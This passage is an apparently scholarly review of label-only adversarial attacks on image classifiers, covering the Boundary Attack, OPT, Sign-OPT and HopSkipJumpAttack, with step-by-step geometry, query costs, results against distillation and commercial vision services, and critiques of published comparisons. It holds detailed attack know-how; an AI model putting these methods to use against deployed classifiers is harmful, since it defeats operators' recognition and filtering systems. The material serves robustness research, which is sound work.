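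In the same picture, the walk ends at (1.8, 2.4), the nearest adversarial point. The circle around the origin only touches the boundary there, so a sideways step in either direction leaves $O$.

### Why about half the sideways steps should succeed

If the current point lies on a flat boundary, half of all very short sideways steps in random directions succeed, because whenever one direction leads into $O$, the opposite one leads out. Brendel and colleagues use this to set $\delta$. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps succeed, they take this to mean that the step is too long for the boundary to look flat, and shorten it. If the share is close to half or higher, they lengthen it. They adjust $\epsilon$ in the same way, using the success rate of the inward steps, and consider the attack finished when $\epsilon$ is close to zero.

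Long steps fail more often even on a perfectly flat boundary, because the sphere bends back towards $x_o$. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the normal vector and the line from $x_o$ to the current point. Let $w$ measure how far the random sideways direction leans towards the normal vector, from $-1$ to 1, where 1 is the most that any sideways direction can. For small $\delta$, the sideways step stays in $O$ when

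$$w \tan\alpha \geq \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

In two dimensions $w$ is always 1 or $-1$, but in 150,528 dimensions its magnitude is typically about 1/388. With that many dimensions and the example's 53-degree angle, a sideways step of one thousandth of the distance succeeds 44 per cent of the time, and a step of one hundredth succeeds only 7 per cent of the time.

The high dimension also limits how much a successful step can gain. After it, the attacker can move inwards by at most a fraction

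$$\epsilon_{\max} = \delta\, w \tan\alpha - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

of the distance. The average gain is largest when about 27 per cent of the sideways steps succeed, and it is then roughly $0.2 \tan^2\alpha / D$ per step. At 53 degrees that is about 2.4 millionths of the distance.

Adding up these gains gives a rough estimate of how many queries the whole walk takes. Suppose the boundary is one flat surface, the attacker always uses the best $\delta$, and each step takes one query and makes the largest possible gain. Starting from far away, the attacker would need about 15,000 queries to come within five times the smallest possible distance, 107,000 to come within twice that distance, and 650,000 to come within 10 per cent of it. Progress is fast at first, when $\alpha$ is close to 90 degrees, and slows as the direction improves. A real attacker has to find good step sizes by trial and often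 uses two queries for a step.

The walk also wastes information, because the attacker keeps no record of rejected steps. Each one shows a direction that leads out of $O$, which gives some information about the normal vector. Chen and colleagues name this waste as one source of the attack's inefficiency. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) likewise attributes runs of hundreds of thousands of updates to brute-force sampling.

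### How close it came, and at what cost

Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with three attacks that use gradients, on 250 ImageNet pictures and three networks. The table gives the untargeted results on ResNet-50 for two of those three attacks. A forward pass runs a picture through the network and corresponds to one query. A backward pass computes a gradient and requires the network's weights. The pass counts are averages over 20 pictures. The second column gives the published median converted to a root-mean-square change per colour value on a 0–255 scale, assuming that the published figures use pixel values between 0 and 1.

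| Attack | Median change per colour value | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.07 | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.08 | 1,200,000 | 0 |

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current picture and steps to the nearest class boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a weighted sum of the distortion and a loss that penalises the original label. The Boundary Attack used no gradients, and its distortion was 15 per cent larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than Carlini and Wagner's. It needed about 38 times as many passes through the network as Carlini and Wagner's attack, counting both forward and backward passes. The changes are far smaller than the gap between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file, so the rounding needed to save the picture would probably erase much of the attack.

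It is surprising that an attacker who sees only labels did better than one who sees everything. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the constant in Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they say Brendel and colleagues did not tune for each picture. Brendel and colleagues say only that they used the original code's default settings. With the constant tuned, Cheng and colleagues measured a mean $\ell_2$ distortion of 1.94 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on ResNet-50. The Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after about 123,000 queries and 3.77 after 261,000. The latter is nearly double the white-box figure, but Cheng and colleagues stopped at about a fifth of the queries that Brendel and colleagues used. Calling the Boundary Attack "comparable to gradient-based attacks" is therefore fair, but only when it runs to the end.

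In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack's distortion was larger than Carlini and Wagner's, by about 32 per cent on VGG-19 and about 5 per cent on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who only wants a change that people overlook can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only a cat, but the network still labelled the image a Dalmatian. They also ran the attack ten times on one picture, and it ended at essentially two solutions, about equally far from the original. The starting point hardly affected the final distance for that picture, but nothing guarantees this in general. Cheng and colleagues objected to the lack of any guarantee and proposed another method, with the first convergence proof for this setting.

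The attack did badly with small query budgets. In the ResNet-50 comparison by Chen and colleagues, its median distortion fell by only 13 per cent between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and most of its progress came later. The flat-boundary estimate predicts steady progress from the beginning, so the slow start probably comes more from how the step sizes were tuned than from the lack of scores. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) support this explanation in *Guessing Smart*. They found that the success statistics were very noisy in runs of under 15,000 queries and that the original adjustment rule did more harm than good. They replaced it with one that shortens both steps after each failure and restores them after a success.

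### Why hidden gradients did not help the defender

Some defences make gradient-based attacks fail through gradient masking. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) describes this as destroying the gradients that the attacks rely on instead of reducing the model's error.

Defensive distillation is the standard example. A classifier usually turns its raw scores $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

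$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, say 100, then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. When the second network goes into use, the defender sets $T$ back to 1.

During training, the second network learns raw scores about 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division by 100, and the scores stay that large once the division is removed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added up the absolute raw scores for each picture of a handwritten digit and found an average sum of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. With two classes and a lead in raw score of 5, the losing class gets a probability of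 0.7 per cent, and a small change to the picture visibly shifts it. With a lead of 500, the probability is about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in single precision, so the computed gradient is also zero.

The defence had looked excellent because it reduced one attack's success rate to 0.45 per cent. Carlini and Wagner divided the raw scores by $T$ again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes. Their targeted attack then succeeded on 96.4 per cent of pictures and changed 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time on an ordinary network, although they note that they had adapted it to distilled networks.

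An attacker who sees only labels never meets this obstacle. Dividing or multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their order alone, so

$$\arg\max_k z_k = \arg\max_k \frac{z_k}{T}.$$

Each input keeps its top-1 label, so the boundary does not move. The walk depends on where the label changes, not on how steeply the probabilities change there. To stop it, a defender would have to move the boundary further from the picture or make the answers near the boundary unreliable.

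Training a second network could still move the boundary somewhat, so Brendel and colleagues tested the defence directly. They ran the Boundary Attack, using only the top label, on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The simplest gradient-based attack, which takes a single step along the gradient, failed on both. The Boundary Attack succeeded, with a median distortion 8 per cent larger than on the ordinary network for MNIST and 52 per cent larger for CIFAR-10 (after taking square roots of the published figures). Brendel and colleagues call the results fairly similar. That is generous for CIFAR-10, where the increase may be a real gain in robustness, though far less than the near-total protection that the early tests had suggested.

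Chen and colleagues later repeated the MNIST test with their own label-only attack. It fooled the distilled network on 86 per cent of pictures within 1,000 queries and on 99 per cent within 50,000, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Boundary Attack produced no adversarial examples within 1,000 queries, but with enough queries it matched the white-box attacks in $\ell_2$ distance. Distillation therefore didn't stop either attack when the query budget was large enough.

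### A test on a commercial service

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One model recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. The service returned a confidence score with each name, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. The attack succeeded if the service reported a different name or none.

Brendel and colleagues show five altered pictures for each model and say that Clarifai's models were generally harder to attack than ImageNet networks. A few changes were as small as in the laboratory tests. Most had a mean squared size between 0.001 and 0.01, or roughly 8 to 26 steps per colour value, and some left slightly noticeable noise. They selected the pictures and give no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on a system whose design the attacker doesn't know, but not how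 reliably it works.

### Turning labels into a score

Ilyas and colleagues already had an attack for classifiers that reveal the score of the top class. The targeted version starts from an image of the target class and alternates between two steps. The first moves every pixel value as close to the original image as it can while keeping the target class on top. The second follows an estimated gradient to raise the target class's score, so that the pixels can then move closer to the original.

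When the classifier returns only labels, they replace the missing score with a measure of how well the label survives noise. They add a different random pattern to each of $m$ copies of the picture and count how many copies keep the target label $t$:

$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[cl(x + \mu\delta_i) = t\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, each entry of $\delta_i$ is a random number between $-1$ and 1, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the noise. If the classifier returns several ranked labels, the attacker can get a finer measure by using the rank of the target class in each copy.

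The share rises as the picture moves deeper into $O$, because fewer noisy copies fall outside it. It can therefore stand in for a score, but only very close to the boundary. Ilyas and colleagues used $m = 50$ and $\mu = 0.001$ on pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. Each copy then lies about 0.3 away from the picture in $\ell_2$ distance, but almost all of that movement is along the boundary, and a copy typically moves only 0.0006 in the direction of the normal vector. If the boundary is flat, about half the copies keep the label when the picture lies on it, and about 98 per cent do when the picture is 0.0012 inside. Much deeper than that, all 50 copies return the same label, so the share stops changing. Pulling the picture towards the original as far as possible without losing the label helps to keep it in this narrow band.

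Even inside the band, the measure is imprecise. When the true share is one half, an estimate from 50 copies is typically off by about 7 percentage points.

### What the missing scores cost

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, at three levels of access, changing no pixel value by more than 0.05. They tested 1,000 images when the attacker could see scores and 100 when it could see only labels. Each gradient estimate used 50 noise patterns, which takes 50 queries if scores are available. With only labels, the attacker has to query 50 noisy copies for each pattern, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries.

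| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Queries per gradient estimate | Median as a number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | 50 | 231 |
| Top score only | 93.6% | 49,624 | 50 | 992 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 | 2,500 | 1,080 |

Losing all the scores raised the median number of queries by a factor of 234. Most of that increase comes between the last two rows, where the number of queries rises 54-fold. The number of gradient estimates barely changes, from 992 to 1,080, because the label-only attack is nearly the same as the one above it, except that it uses 50 labels to estimate each score. Ilyas and colleagues chose to average 50 labels into one number. The label-only restriction doesn't require this, and averaging discards the information about which noise patterns changed the label.

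The restriction itself accounts for more of the 4.3-fold increase between the first two rows. An attacker who sees every score can start from the original picture and watch the target class's probability rise from the first step. If only the top score is visible, the attacker can't see the target class until it ranks first, so has to start from a picture of that class and work back towards the original. This took about four times as many gradient estimates. Attackers who see only the top label also have to start from a picture of the target class, at least for targeted attacks.

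The success rates are weaker evidence of the restriction's effect. With 100 pictures, a rate of 90 per cent has a standard error of 3 points, so the difference from 93.6 per cent could be chance, though the difference from 99.2 per cent is too large for that.

Brunner and colleagues compared label-only attacks on the same type of network, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target class. When they reran the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, it needed a median of 2.48 million queries, in line with the published figure, and never succeeded in fewer than 276,000. When they ran the Boundary Attack with their own step sizes and a starting picture close to the original, it succeeded on 33 per cent of pictures within 15,000 queries. Their own version, which draws its random steps from better-chosen distributions, needed a median of 5,432 queries, less than half of what Ilyas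 and colleagues had needed with every score visible.

The comparison favors the later attacks, because Brunner and colleagues counted a success when the $\ell_2$ distance fell below 25.89. Changing every pixel value by exactly 0.05 gives that distance, so every picture that meets the limit of Ilyas and colleagues also meets this one, but a picture with a few large changes can meet the $\ell_2$ limit alone. Chen and colleagues' 2019 label-only attack was measured in the stricter $\ell_\infty$ norm, though on ResNet-50. After 20,000 queries, its median targeted distortion was 0.091, nearly twice the limit of 0.05. On that evidence, hiding the scores did make a targeted attack need more queries, but most of the 234-fold gap came from how Ilyas and colleagues used the labels.

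They also made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, label a photograph of skiers as "dog" while changing each pixel value by at most 0.1. They used the confidence scores that the service returned, so this demonstration isn't evidence about the label-only case.

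## 2018–2020: turning labels into a distance that can be minimised

An attacker who sees only labels can use binary search to measure the distance to the boundary along a line. Cheng and colleagues built their 2018 attack, OPT, on this measurement. The attacker adjusts a direction and measures how far away the adversarial region lies along it, instead of moving a picture and checking its label. Because this distance is a number, ordinary methods for minimising a function work again. Each measurement requires a search, but a 2019 successor, Sign-OPT, avoids most of these searches.

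### The ray distance

For a direction $\theta$ from the original picture $x_o$, the ray distance is

$$g(\theta) = \inf\left\{\lambda > 0 : x_o + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \in O\right\},$$

the smallest distance at which the ray enters the adversarial region. OPT looks for the direction with the smallest $g$. Every adversarial point lies on some ray from $x_o$, so the smallest ray distance is also the smallest possible distortion. The length of $\theta$ makes no difference, and a targeted attack differs from an untargeted one only in what $O$ contains.

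In 2006, Comesaña and colleagues minimised the square of this distance to remove watermarks, running one binary search per pixel in every round. OPT instead uses 20 random directions per round. RayS, a later method reviewed in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, minimises the same distance over directions whose components are all plus or minus one.

A label jumps when a point crosses the boundary, but the place where a ray crosses it usually moves gradually as the ray turns. For a flat boundary at distance $h$ with normal vector $n$,

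$$g(\theta) = \frac{h\lVert\theta\rVert}{n^\top\theta}.$$

In the plane of the earlier example, where $h = 3$ and $n = (0.6, 0.8)$, the distance is 5 along (1, 0), 4.43 along (1, 0.1) and 4.03 along (1, 0.2).

This fails in two situations. As the ray turns towards (0.8, −0.6), it becomes parallel to the boundary and $g$ grows without limit. Beyond that direction, the ray never meets $O$, so $g$ is infinite. On real pictures, the limits on pixel values also cut each ray short, so Cheng and colleagues add those limits to the definition.

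The distance can also jump when $O$ has separate pieces. Suppose $O$ also contained a small disc of radius 0.1 around (3.9, 0). The ray along (1, 0) would enter the disc at 3.8. If the attacker turned the ray upwards by 1.5 degrees, it would miss the disc and not reach $O$ until 4.83. An attacker who tried only small turns would stay at 3.8 and never find the point at distance 3. Cheng and colleagues therefore call $g$ "usually continuous", and *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* claims only local continuity.

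### One round of OPT

The attacker knows the current direction $\theta$ and its distance. They draw a random vector $u$, with each component from a normal distribution, and compute

$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\, u, \qquad \beta = 0.005.$$

If the distance falls, the fraction is negative, so moving against $\hat{g}$ turns the ray towards $u$. One random vector gives a very noisy estimate in high dimensions, so Cheng and colleagues average the estimates from 20. They then replace $\theta$ by $\theta - \eta\hat{g}$ and choose the step size $\eta$ by a backtracking line search, which shortens a trial step until the distance falls. The search uses extra queries but avoids tuning the step size by hand.

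Each of the 20 new distances needs its own search, in steps of 1 per cent from the old distance and then by halving.

If $\theta = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$, the new direction is (1, 0.005). The distance falls from 5 to 4.967, so the estimated slope is −6.6 (the exact value is −6.67). To find the new distance, the attack first queries the points at 5, which is adversarial, and 4.95, which isn't, and then searches the interval of 0.05 between them. Dividing by 0.005 multiplies any error in the distance by 200, so a tolerance of 0.01 could cause an error of 2 in the slope. A tolerance of 0.0005 keeps the error within 0.1 and takes seven more queries, for a total of nine. Twenty directions therefore take 180 queries per round, not counting the line search.

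A larger change of direction requires less precision but a longer search. For the direction (1, 0.1), the attacker needs one query at distance 5, twelve steps inwards and six halvings to find the distance of 4.434 to within 0.001. These 19 queries give a slope of −5.7, which is further from the exact value because the distance doesn't fall in a straight line.

### What the convergence proof covers

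The proof by Cheng and colleagues bounds the number of rounds. It assumes that $g$ has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, meaning that the slope cannot change faster than some fixed rate $L$. To bring the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over the rounds, down to $\delta^2$, the attack then needs at most

$$O\left(\frac{D}{\delta^2}\right)$$

rounds, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the bound by four. If $g$ may have kinks but still changes at a bounded rate, the bound rises to $O(D^2/\delta^3)$.

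A small gradient does not imply a small distortion. In the disc example, the gradient is zero at the local minimum of 3.8. The assumption also rules out the jump at the disc's edge. The proof requires $\beta$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/D$, but the experiments used 0.005 for both small and large pictures. The proof also requires each search to be accurate to about $\beta\delta^2$, though the extra precision takes few queries.

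### How much OPT saved

Cheng and colleagues compared OPT with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet pictures, using a ResNet-50 network. Both attacks start from an adversarial picture and reduce its distortion, so both always succeed and must be compared by distortion and number of queries together.

| Attack | Mean queries | Mean $\ell_2$ distortion |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 | 5.98 |
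| OPT | 127,086 | 4.71 |
| OPT | 237,342 | 3.11 |
| Boundary Attack | 260,797 | 3.77 |

With full access to the network, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a distortion of 1.94. Near 125,000 queries, OPT's distortion was 21 per cent smaller than the Boundary Attack's. Interpolating between OPT's last two rows suggests that it would have reached 3.77 after about 186,000 queries, roughly 30 per cent fewer than the Boundary Attack needed.

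Cheng and colleagues claim that OPT needs three to four times fewer queries overall, but that figure fits their results on handwritten digits better than those on ImageNet. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, OPT did slightly worse than the Boundary Attack, with a distortion of 0.237 against 0.221 at about 141,000 queries each. A distance that varies smoothly was easier to analyse, but the many queries needed to keep measuring it offset much of the advantage.

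### One query instead of a search

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, kept the ray distance and dropped most of the measuring. To find out whether a new direction is better, the attacker needs only one query, at the old distance along the new direction:

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta + \epsilon u) - g(\theta)\big) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x_o + g(\theta)\dfrac{\theta + \epsilon u}{\lVert\theta + \epsilon u\rVert} \in O,\\[2mm] +1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

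Here $\epsilon$ is a small step, like $\beta$ in OPT. If the point is adversarial, the ray has already entered $O$, so the distance has fallen; otherwise it has presumably risen.

In the plane, the attacker at (1, 0) tests (1, 0.1) by querying the point at distance 5 in that direction, (4.98, 0.50), which is adversarial. This takes one query instead of 19, and the attacker learns that $g$ has fallen below 5, but not that it has fallen to 4.43.

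The Boundary Attack made the same query when it stepped sideways from (5, 0). It also tried (4.98, −0.50), found it non-adversarial and discarded it. Sign-OPT uses both answers. The first gives a sign of −1 for $u = (0, 1)$, and the second gives +1 for $u = (0, -1)$. Multiplying each sign by its vector gives (0, −1) both times, so the failed step counts as much as the successful one.

The test can err in two ways. A non-adversarial answer at distance 5 doesn't rule out a thin piece of $O$ at a smaller distance, so the test can wrongly report that the distance has risen even when the old distance is exact. The old distance also comes from a binary search that keeps the adversarial end, so it may be slightly too large. If the attacker had measured 5.01 instead of 5, the direction (1, −0.001), whose distance is 5.007, would wrongly seem better. Sign-OPT therefore still needs a precise search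 for the current direction, though not for every random one.

The attacker repeats the test for $Q$ random vectors and averages:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta + \epsilon u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\, u_q.$$

Cheng and colleagues set $Q = 200$. They start from the best of 100 random directions. After each estimate, they run the same line search as OPT and measure the new distance. Smaller values of $Q$ gave noisier estimates and slower progress, but the attack ended at about the same distortion.

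### What the missing magnitude was worth

Averaging signs gives every random direction equal weight. If $g$ falls ten times as steeply along one direction as along a perpendicular one, a step based on exact slopes would move ten times as far along the first. A step based on signs moves equally far along both, so it points 39 degrees away from the exact-slope step.

Over many random directions these errors partly cancel. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure*, whose own method, Prior-OPT, adds directions from surrogate models, gives a formula for the expected cosine of the angle between Sign-OPT's estimate and the true gradient. With $Q$ perpendicular directions in $D$ dimensions it is close to

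$$\sqrt{\frac{2Q}{\pi D}}.$$

For 200 directions and the usual colour image, this cosine is 0.029. With exact slopes along the same directions, the best possible estimate has a cosine of about $\sqrt{Q/D}$, or 0.036, so discarding the magnitudes loses about a fifth of the alignment. Most of the misalignment arises because 200 directions cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions, although the paper calls the loss of accuracy from discarding the magnitudes significant.

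An attacker can recover the fifth of the cosine lost by using only signs by testing $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as many directions. Using signs therefore needs fewer queries whenever measuring a distance takes more than about 1.57 queries, and in the plane it took nine. With about 180 queries, OPT can measure 20 slopes, which would give a cosine of 0.012 on the usual colour image. That is less than half of what Sign-OPT gets from 200 queries.

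Cheng and colleagues also tried to get more information from the signs with a variant called SVM-OPT. It looks for the shortest vector that agrees with every observed sign by a fixed margin, which is the problem a support vector machine solves to separate two classes. SVM-OPT performed almost identically to Sign-OPT. The two estimates point the same way when the random directions are perpendicular and equally long, and in high dimensions random directions are nearly so.

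The magnitude is also useful because it shrinks as the attack approaches a minimum. At the best direction in the plane, (0.6, 0.8), a sideways change of 0.005 raises the distance by only 0.00004, so OPT's estimated slope is nearly zero. Sign-OPT gets +1, as it would on a steep slope. Its estimate doesn't shrink near a minimum, so the line search has to detect that no step helps any more.

Cheng and colleagues proved that after $T$ rounds the expected length of the gradient is

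$$O\left(\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{D}{\sqrt{Q}}\right),$$

provided that $g$ is smooth, its gradient is bounded, and the noise in the estimates is symmetric with a single peak. More rounds shrink only the first term. The second depends on the number of directions per round, and halving it takes four times as many. With $Q$ fixed at 200, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the gradient approaches zero, however long the attack runs.

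*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the faster ARS-OPT and derives a convergence rate of $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT by assuming that $g$ is smooth and convex. But a ray distance ignores the length of $\theta$, so it cannot be convex unless it is constant. For example, if the original image is at the origin of a plane and the decision boundary is the line $3x + 4y = 15$, the vectors (0.06, 0.08) and (2, 0) have distances 3 and 5. Convexity would require a distance of at most 4 at their midpoint, (1.03, 0.04), but the distance there is 4.76. The rate therefore applies to an idealised problem, and the evidence for Sign-OPT is mainly experimental.

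### Sign-OPT in tests

Cheng and colleagues tested Sign-OPT on 100 ImageNet pictures, again with ResNet-50. "Guessing Smart" is Brunner and colleagues' improved version of the Boundary Attack, used here without its surrogate model.

| Attack | Distortion after 4,000 queries | After 30,000 | After 160,000 | Share below 3.0 after 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.6 | 17.4 | 4.62 | 41.6% |
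| OPT | 83.9 | 16.8 | 4.27 | 34% |
| Guessing Smart | 16.7 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12% |
| Sign-OPT | 23.2 | 2.99 | 1.21 | 90% |

The paper labels these distortions as averages in its table but calls the ImageNet figure a median in its text. They are probably medians, since exactly half of the pictures had distortions below 3.0 when Sign-OPT's figure was 2.99. Sign-OPT reached a lower distortion after 30,000 queries than OPT did after 160,000, which fits the claimed five- to tenfold reduction in queries. Its final distortion was even lower than the 1.51 of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

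Much of the gain comes from the one-query test. Cheng and colleagues also added this test to ZO-SignSGD, an optimiser that keeps only the sign of each component of the estimated gradient. ZO-SignSGD then needed far fewer queries, though still more than Sign-OPT.

The comparison with the Boundary Attack is less reliable. On the same network, Chen and colleagues had measured a median of 2.7 for the Boundary Attack after 20,000 queries, which is lower than Sign-OPT's figure after 30,000. They had also measured 5.3 for OPT. The images and settings differed, but a sixfold gap between two papers' results for the same attack means that Sign-OPT's lead depends heavily on how the older methods were run.

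Sign-OPT's advantage over OPT and the Boundary Attack is mostly speed, since the differences in distortion shrink with enough queries. *BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) compared the attacks' final solutions on ResNet-50 and found mean distortions of 1.43 for Sign-OPT, 1.67 for OPT and 2.02 for the Boundary Attack.

The attack works poorly with few queries, because 2,000 queries allow fewer than ten rounds. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an Inception-v4 network, Xu and colleagues measured a mean distortion of 48.2 after 2,000 queries and 8.8 after 10,000. Against CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired with text, the mean was still 35.7 after 10,000 queries.

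### Decision trees and local minima

Cheng and colleagues also tested OPT on gradient-boosted decision trees. Such a model adds the outputs of many trees, each of which sorts inputs by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. After about 30,000 queries, the mean $\ell_2$ distortion was 0.17 on HIGGS, a two-class physics dataset, and 0.55 on handwritten digits. On a neural network for the same digits, the mean distortion was still 1.01 after 126,000 queries. The trees were almost as accurate as the network (98.1 per cent against 99.5), but changes about half as large fooled them.

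Cheng and colleagues present this as the first demonstration that boosted trees are vulnerable. This is true at most of label-only attacks, because Kantchelian and colleagues published a white-box attack on tree ensembles in 2015. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) also mentions an early attack on single trees by Papernot and colleagues.

Tree boundaries are made of flat pieces at right angles, which can make $g$ jump. Suppose a point in the plane is adversarial if $x \geq 6$, or if $x \geq 3$ and $y \leq 1$. A ray from the origin with a slope just under one third enters this region at a distance of about 3.16. A slightly steeper ray passes over the corner and enters at about 6.32.

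The result of an attack on trees therefore depends heavily on where it starts. Xiao and colleagues ran Sign-OPT on one digit from about 400 random starting directions. The final distortions ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 on a neural network and from about 0.5 to 1.5 on boosted trees. Their method, BOSH, keeps a pool of directions, regularly drops the worst and draws new ones similar to the best. This cut OPT's mean distortion on trees from 0.169 to 0.103 for HIGGS and from 0.952 to 0.722 for digits. The 0.952 is well above the 0.55 that Cheng and colleagues reported, although Xiao and colleagues say they used the same models.

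For tree ensembles, the method of Kantchelian and colleagues can also compute the smallest possible change exactly, though slowly. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, used it to check the attacks on a digit classifier with 200 trees per class. Sign-OPT's changes were on average 13.9 times as large as necessary in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Zhang and colleagues' white-box attack got within a factor of 2.1 of the minimum. It moves from one combination of tree leaves to the next, so it can cross gaps that trap an attacker who only turns a ray slightly.

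## 2019–2020: estimating the direction of the boundary

Sign-OPT adds up labels to determine which way to turn a ray. HopSkipJumpAttack, qFool and GeoDA use almost the same sum to estimate the normal vector of the decision boundary.

The attacker first finds a boundary point $x_b$ by binary search. They then query points a short distance $\delta$ away in $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$, each of length 1. As before, $\phi$ is $+1$ for a point in $O$ and $-1$ for any other point. The estimate is

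$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_b + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

In other words, the attacker adds the directions that lead into $O$, subtracts the others, and averages.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the binary search ended at (5, 0). From there, short steps right and up lead into $O$, and short steps left and down lead out of it. Adding the directions of the first two steps, (1, 0) and (0, 1), subtracting those of the other two, (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and dividing by four gives (0.5, 0.5). Scaled to length 1, the estimate is (0.71, 0.71), about 8 degrees from the true normal vector (0.6, 0.8).

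The remaining error arises because these four labels show only that both components of the normal vector are positive, not which is larger. A slanted step can provide that information. For example, a short step in the direction (0.8, −0.7) leaves $O$, which would not happen if the two components were equal. With many random directions, the estimate approaches the true normal vector. Each direction to one side of the normal vector has an equally likely mirror image on the other side that gets the same label, so the parts perpendicular to the normal vector cancel and the parts along it add up.

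### How long the test steps should be

The cancellation is exact only on a flat boundary. Chen and colleagues, who developed HopSkipJumpAttack, bounded the error that a curved one can cause. They assume that the gradient of the margin $S$, which is perpendicular to the boundary, changes at a rate of at most $L$. Then

$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{n}],\, \nabla S(x_b)\big) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2D^2}{8\,\lVert\nabla S(x_b)\rVert^2}.$$

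The left side uses the average of infinitely many samples, so the bound covers the estimate's bias but not the noise from using few samples.

The factor $D^2$ comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Curvature can change a label only if the step runs nearly parallel to the boundary, within a band whose width is proportional to $\delta$. The useful part of a random step is its component along the normal vector, which in $D$ dimensions is typically only $1/\sqrt{D}$ of the step's length. The share of steps inside the band therefore grows as $\delta\sqrt{D}$. Dividing this error by the useful component gives a ratio of error to signal that grows as $\delta D$, and the bound contains the square of this ratio. To keep the bound from worsening as pictures get larger, the attacker has to shrink $\delta$ in proportion to $1/D$.

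The estimate also fails if $\delta$ is too small, because a binary search leaves the attacker slightly inside $O$, and steps much shorter than the remaining distance to the boundary all return the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore set $\delta$ to the current distance from the original divided by $D$, and continue the binary search until the gap to the boundary is at most $D^{-3/2}$ times that distance. A typical test step then moves about as far along the normal vector as the largest gap the search can leave. Even with the largest gap, about 16 per cent of the steps leave $O$. In tests on CIFAR-10 with steps from 100 times shorter to 100 times longer, the proposed length gave the estimates that aligned best, on average, with the true gradient.

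At a distance of 40 from the usual colour image, the step size $\delta$ is 0.00027, which typically changes each colour value by less than 1/5000 of a unit on the scale from 0 to 255. Saving the picture in an ordinary image file would round this change away, so with these settings the attack needs a classifier that accepts unrounded numbers.

HopSkipJumpAttack also corrects for an uneven split of the labels. If 90 of 100 test points lie in $O$, the plain sum consists mostly of random directions with the same sign, which adds noise. Chen and colleagues subtract the average label $\bar\phi$ from each label:

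$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \big(\phi(x_b + \delta u_b) - \bar\phi\big)\, u_b.$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is 0.8, so each of the 90 common labels gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the 10 rare ones gets −1.8. The two groups then have equal total weight, and the noise falls by about 40 per cent. The correction helps when $\bar\phi$ is further from zero than about $1/\sqrt{B}$, which for 100 samples means a split more uneven than 55 to 45.

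### From the estimate to a closer picture

Each round $t$ of HopSkipJumpAttack has three parts:

1. Search between the current adversarial picture and the original for a boundary point $x_b$.
2. Estimate the normal vector there from $100\sqrt{t}$ test points.
3. Move from $x_b$ along the estimate by the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$. If the new point isn't adversarial, halve the step until it is.

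The third part moves the picture further from the original, but the next binary search brings it closer than it was before the step. From (5, 0), a step of 5 along (0.71, 0.71) leads to (8.54, 3.54), which is 9.24 from the origin. The search back towards the origin meets the boundary at a distance of 3.49. Another round with the same four test directions reduces the distance to 3.22.

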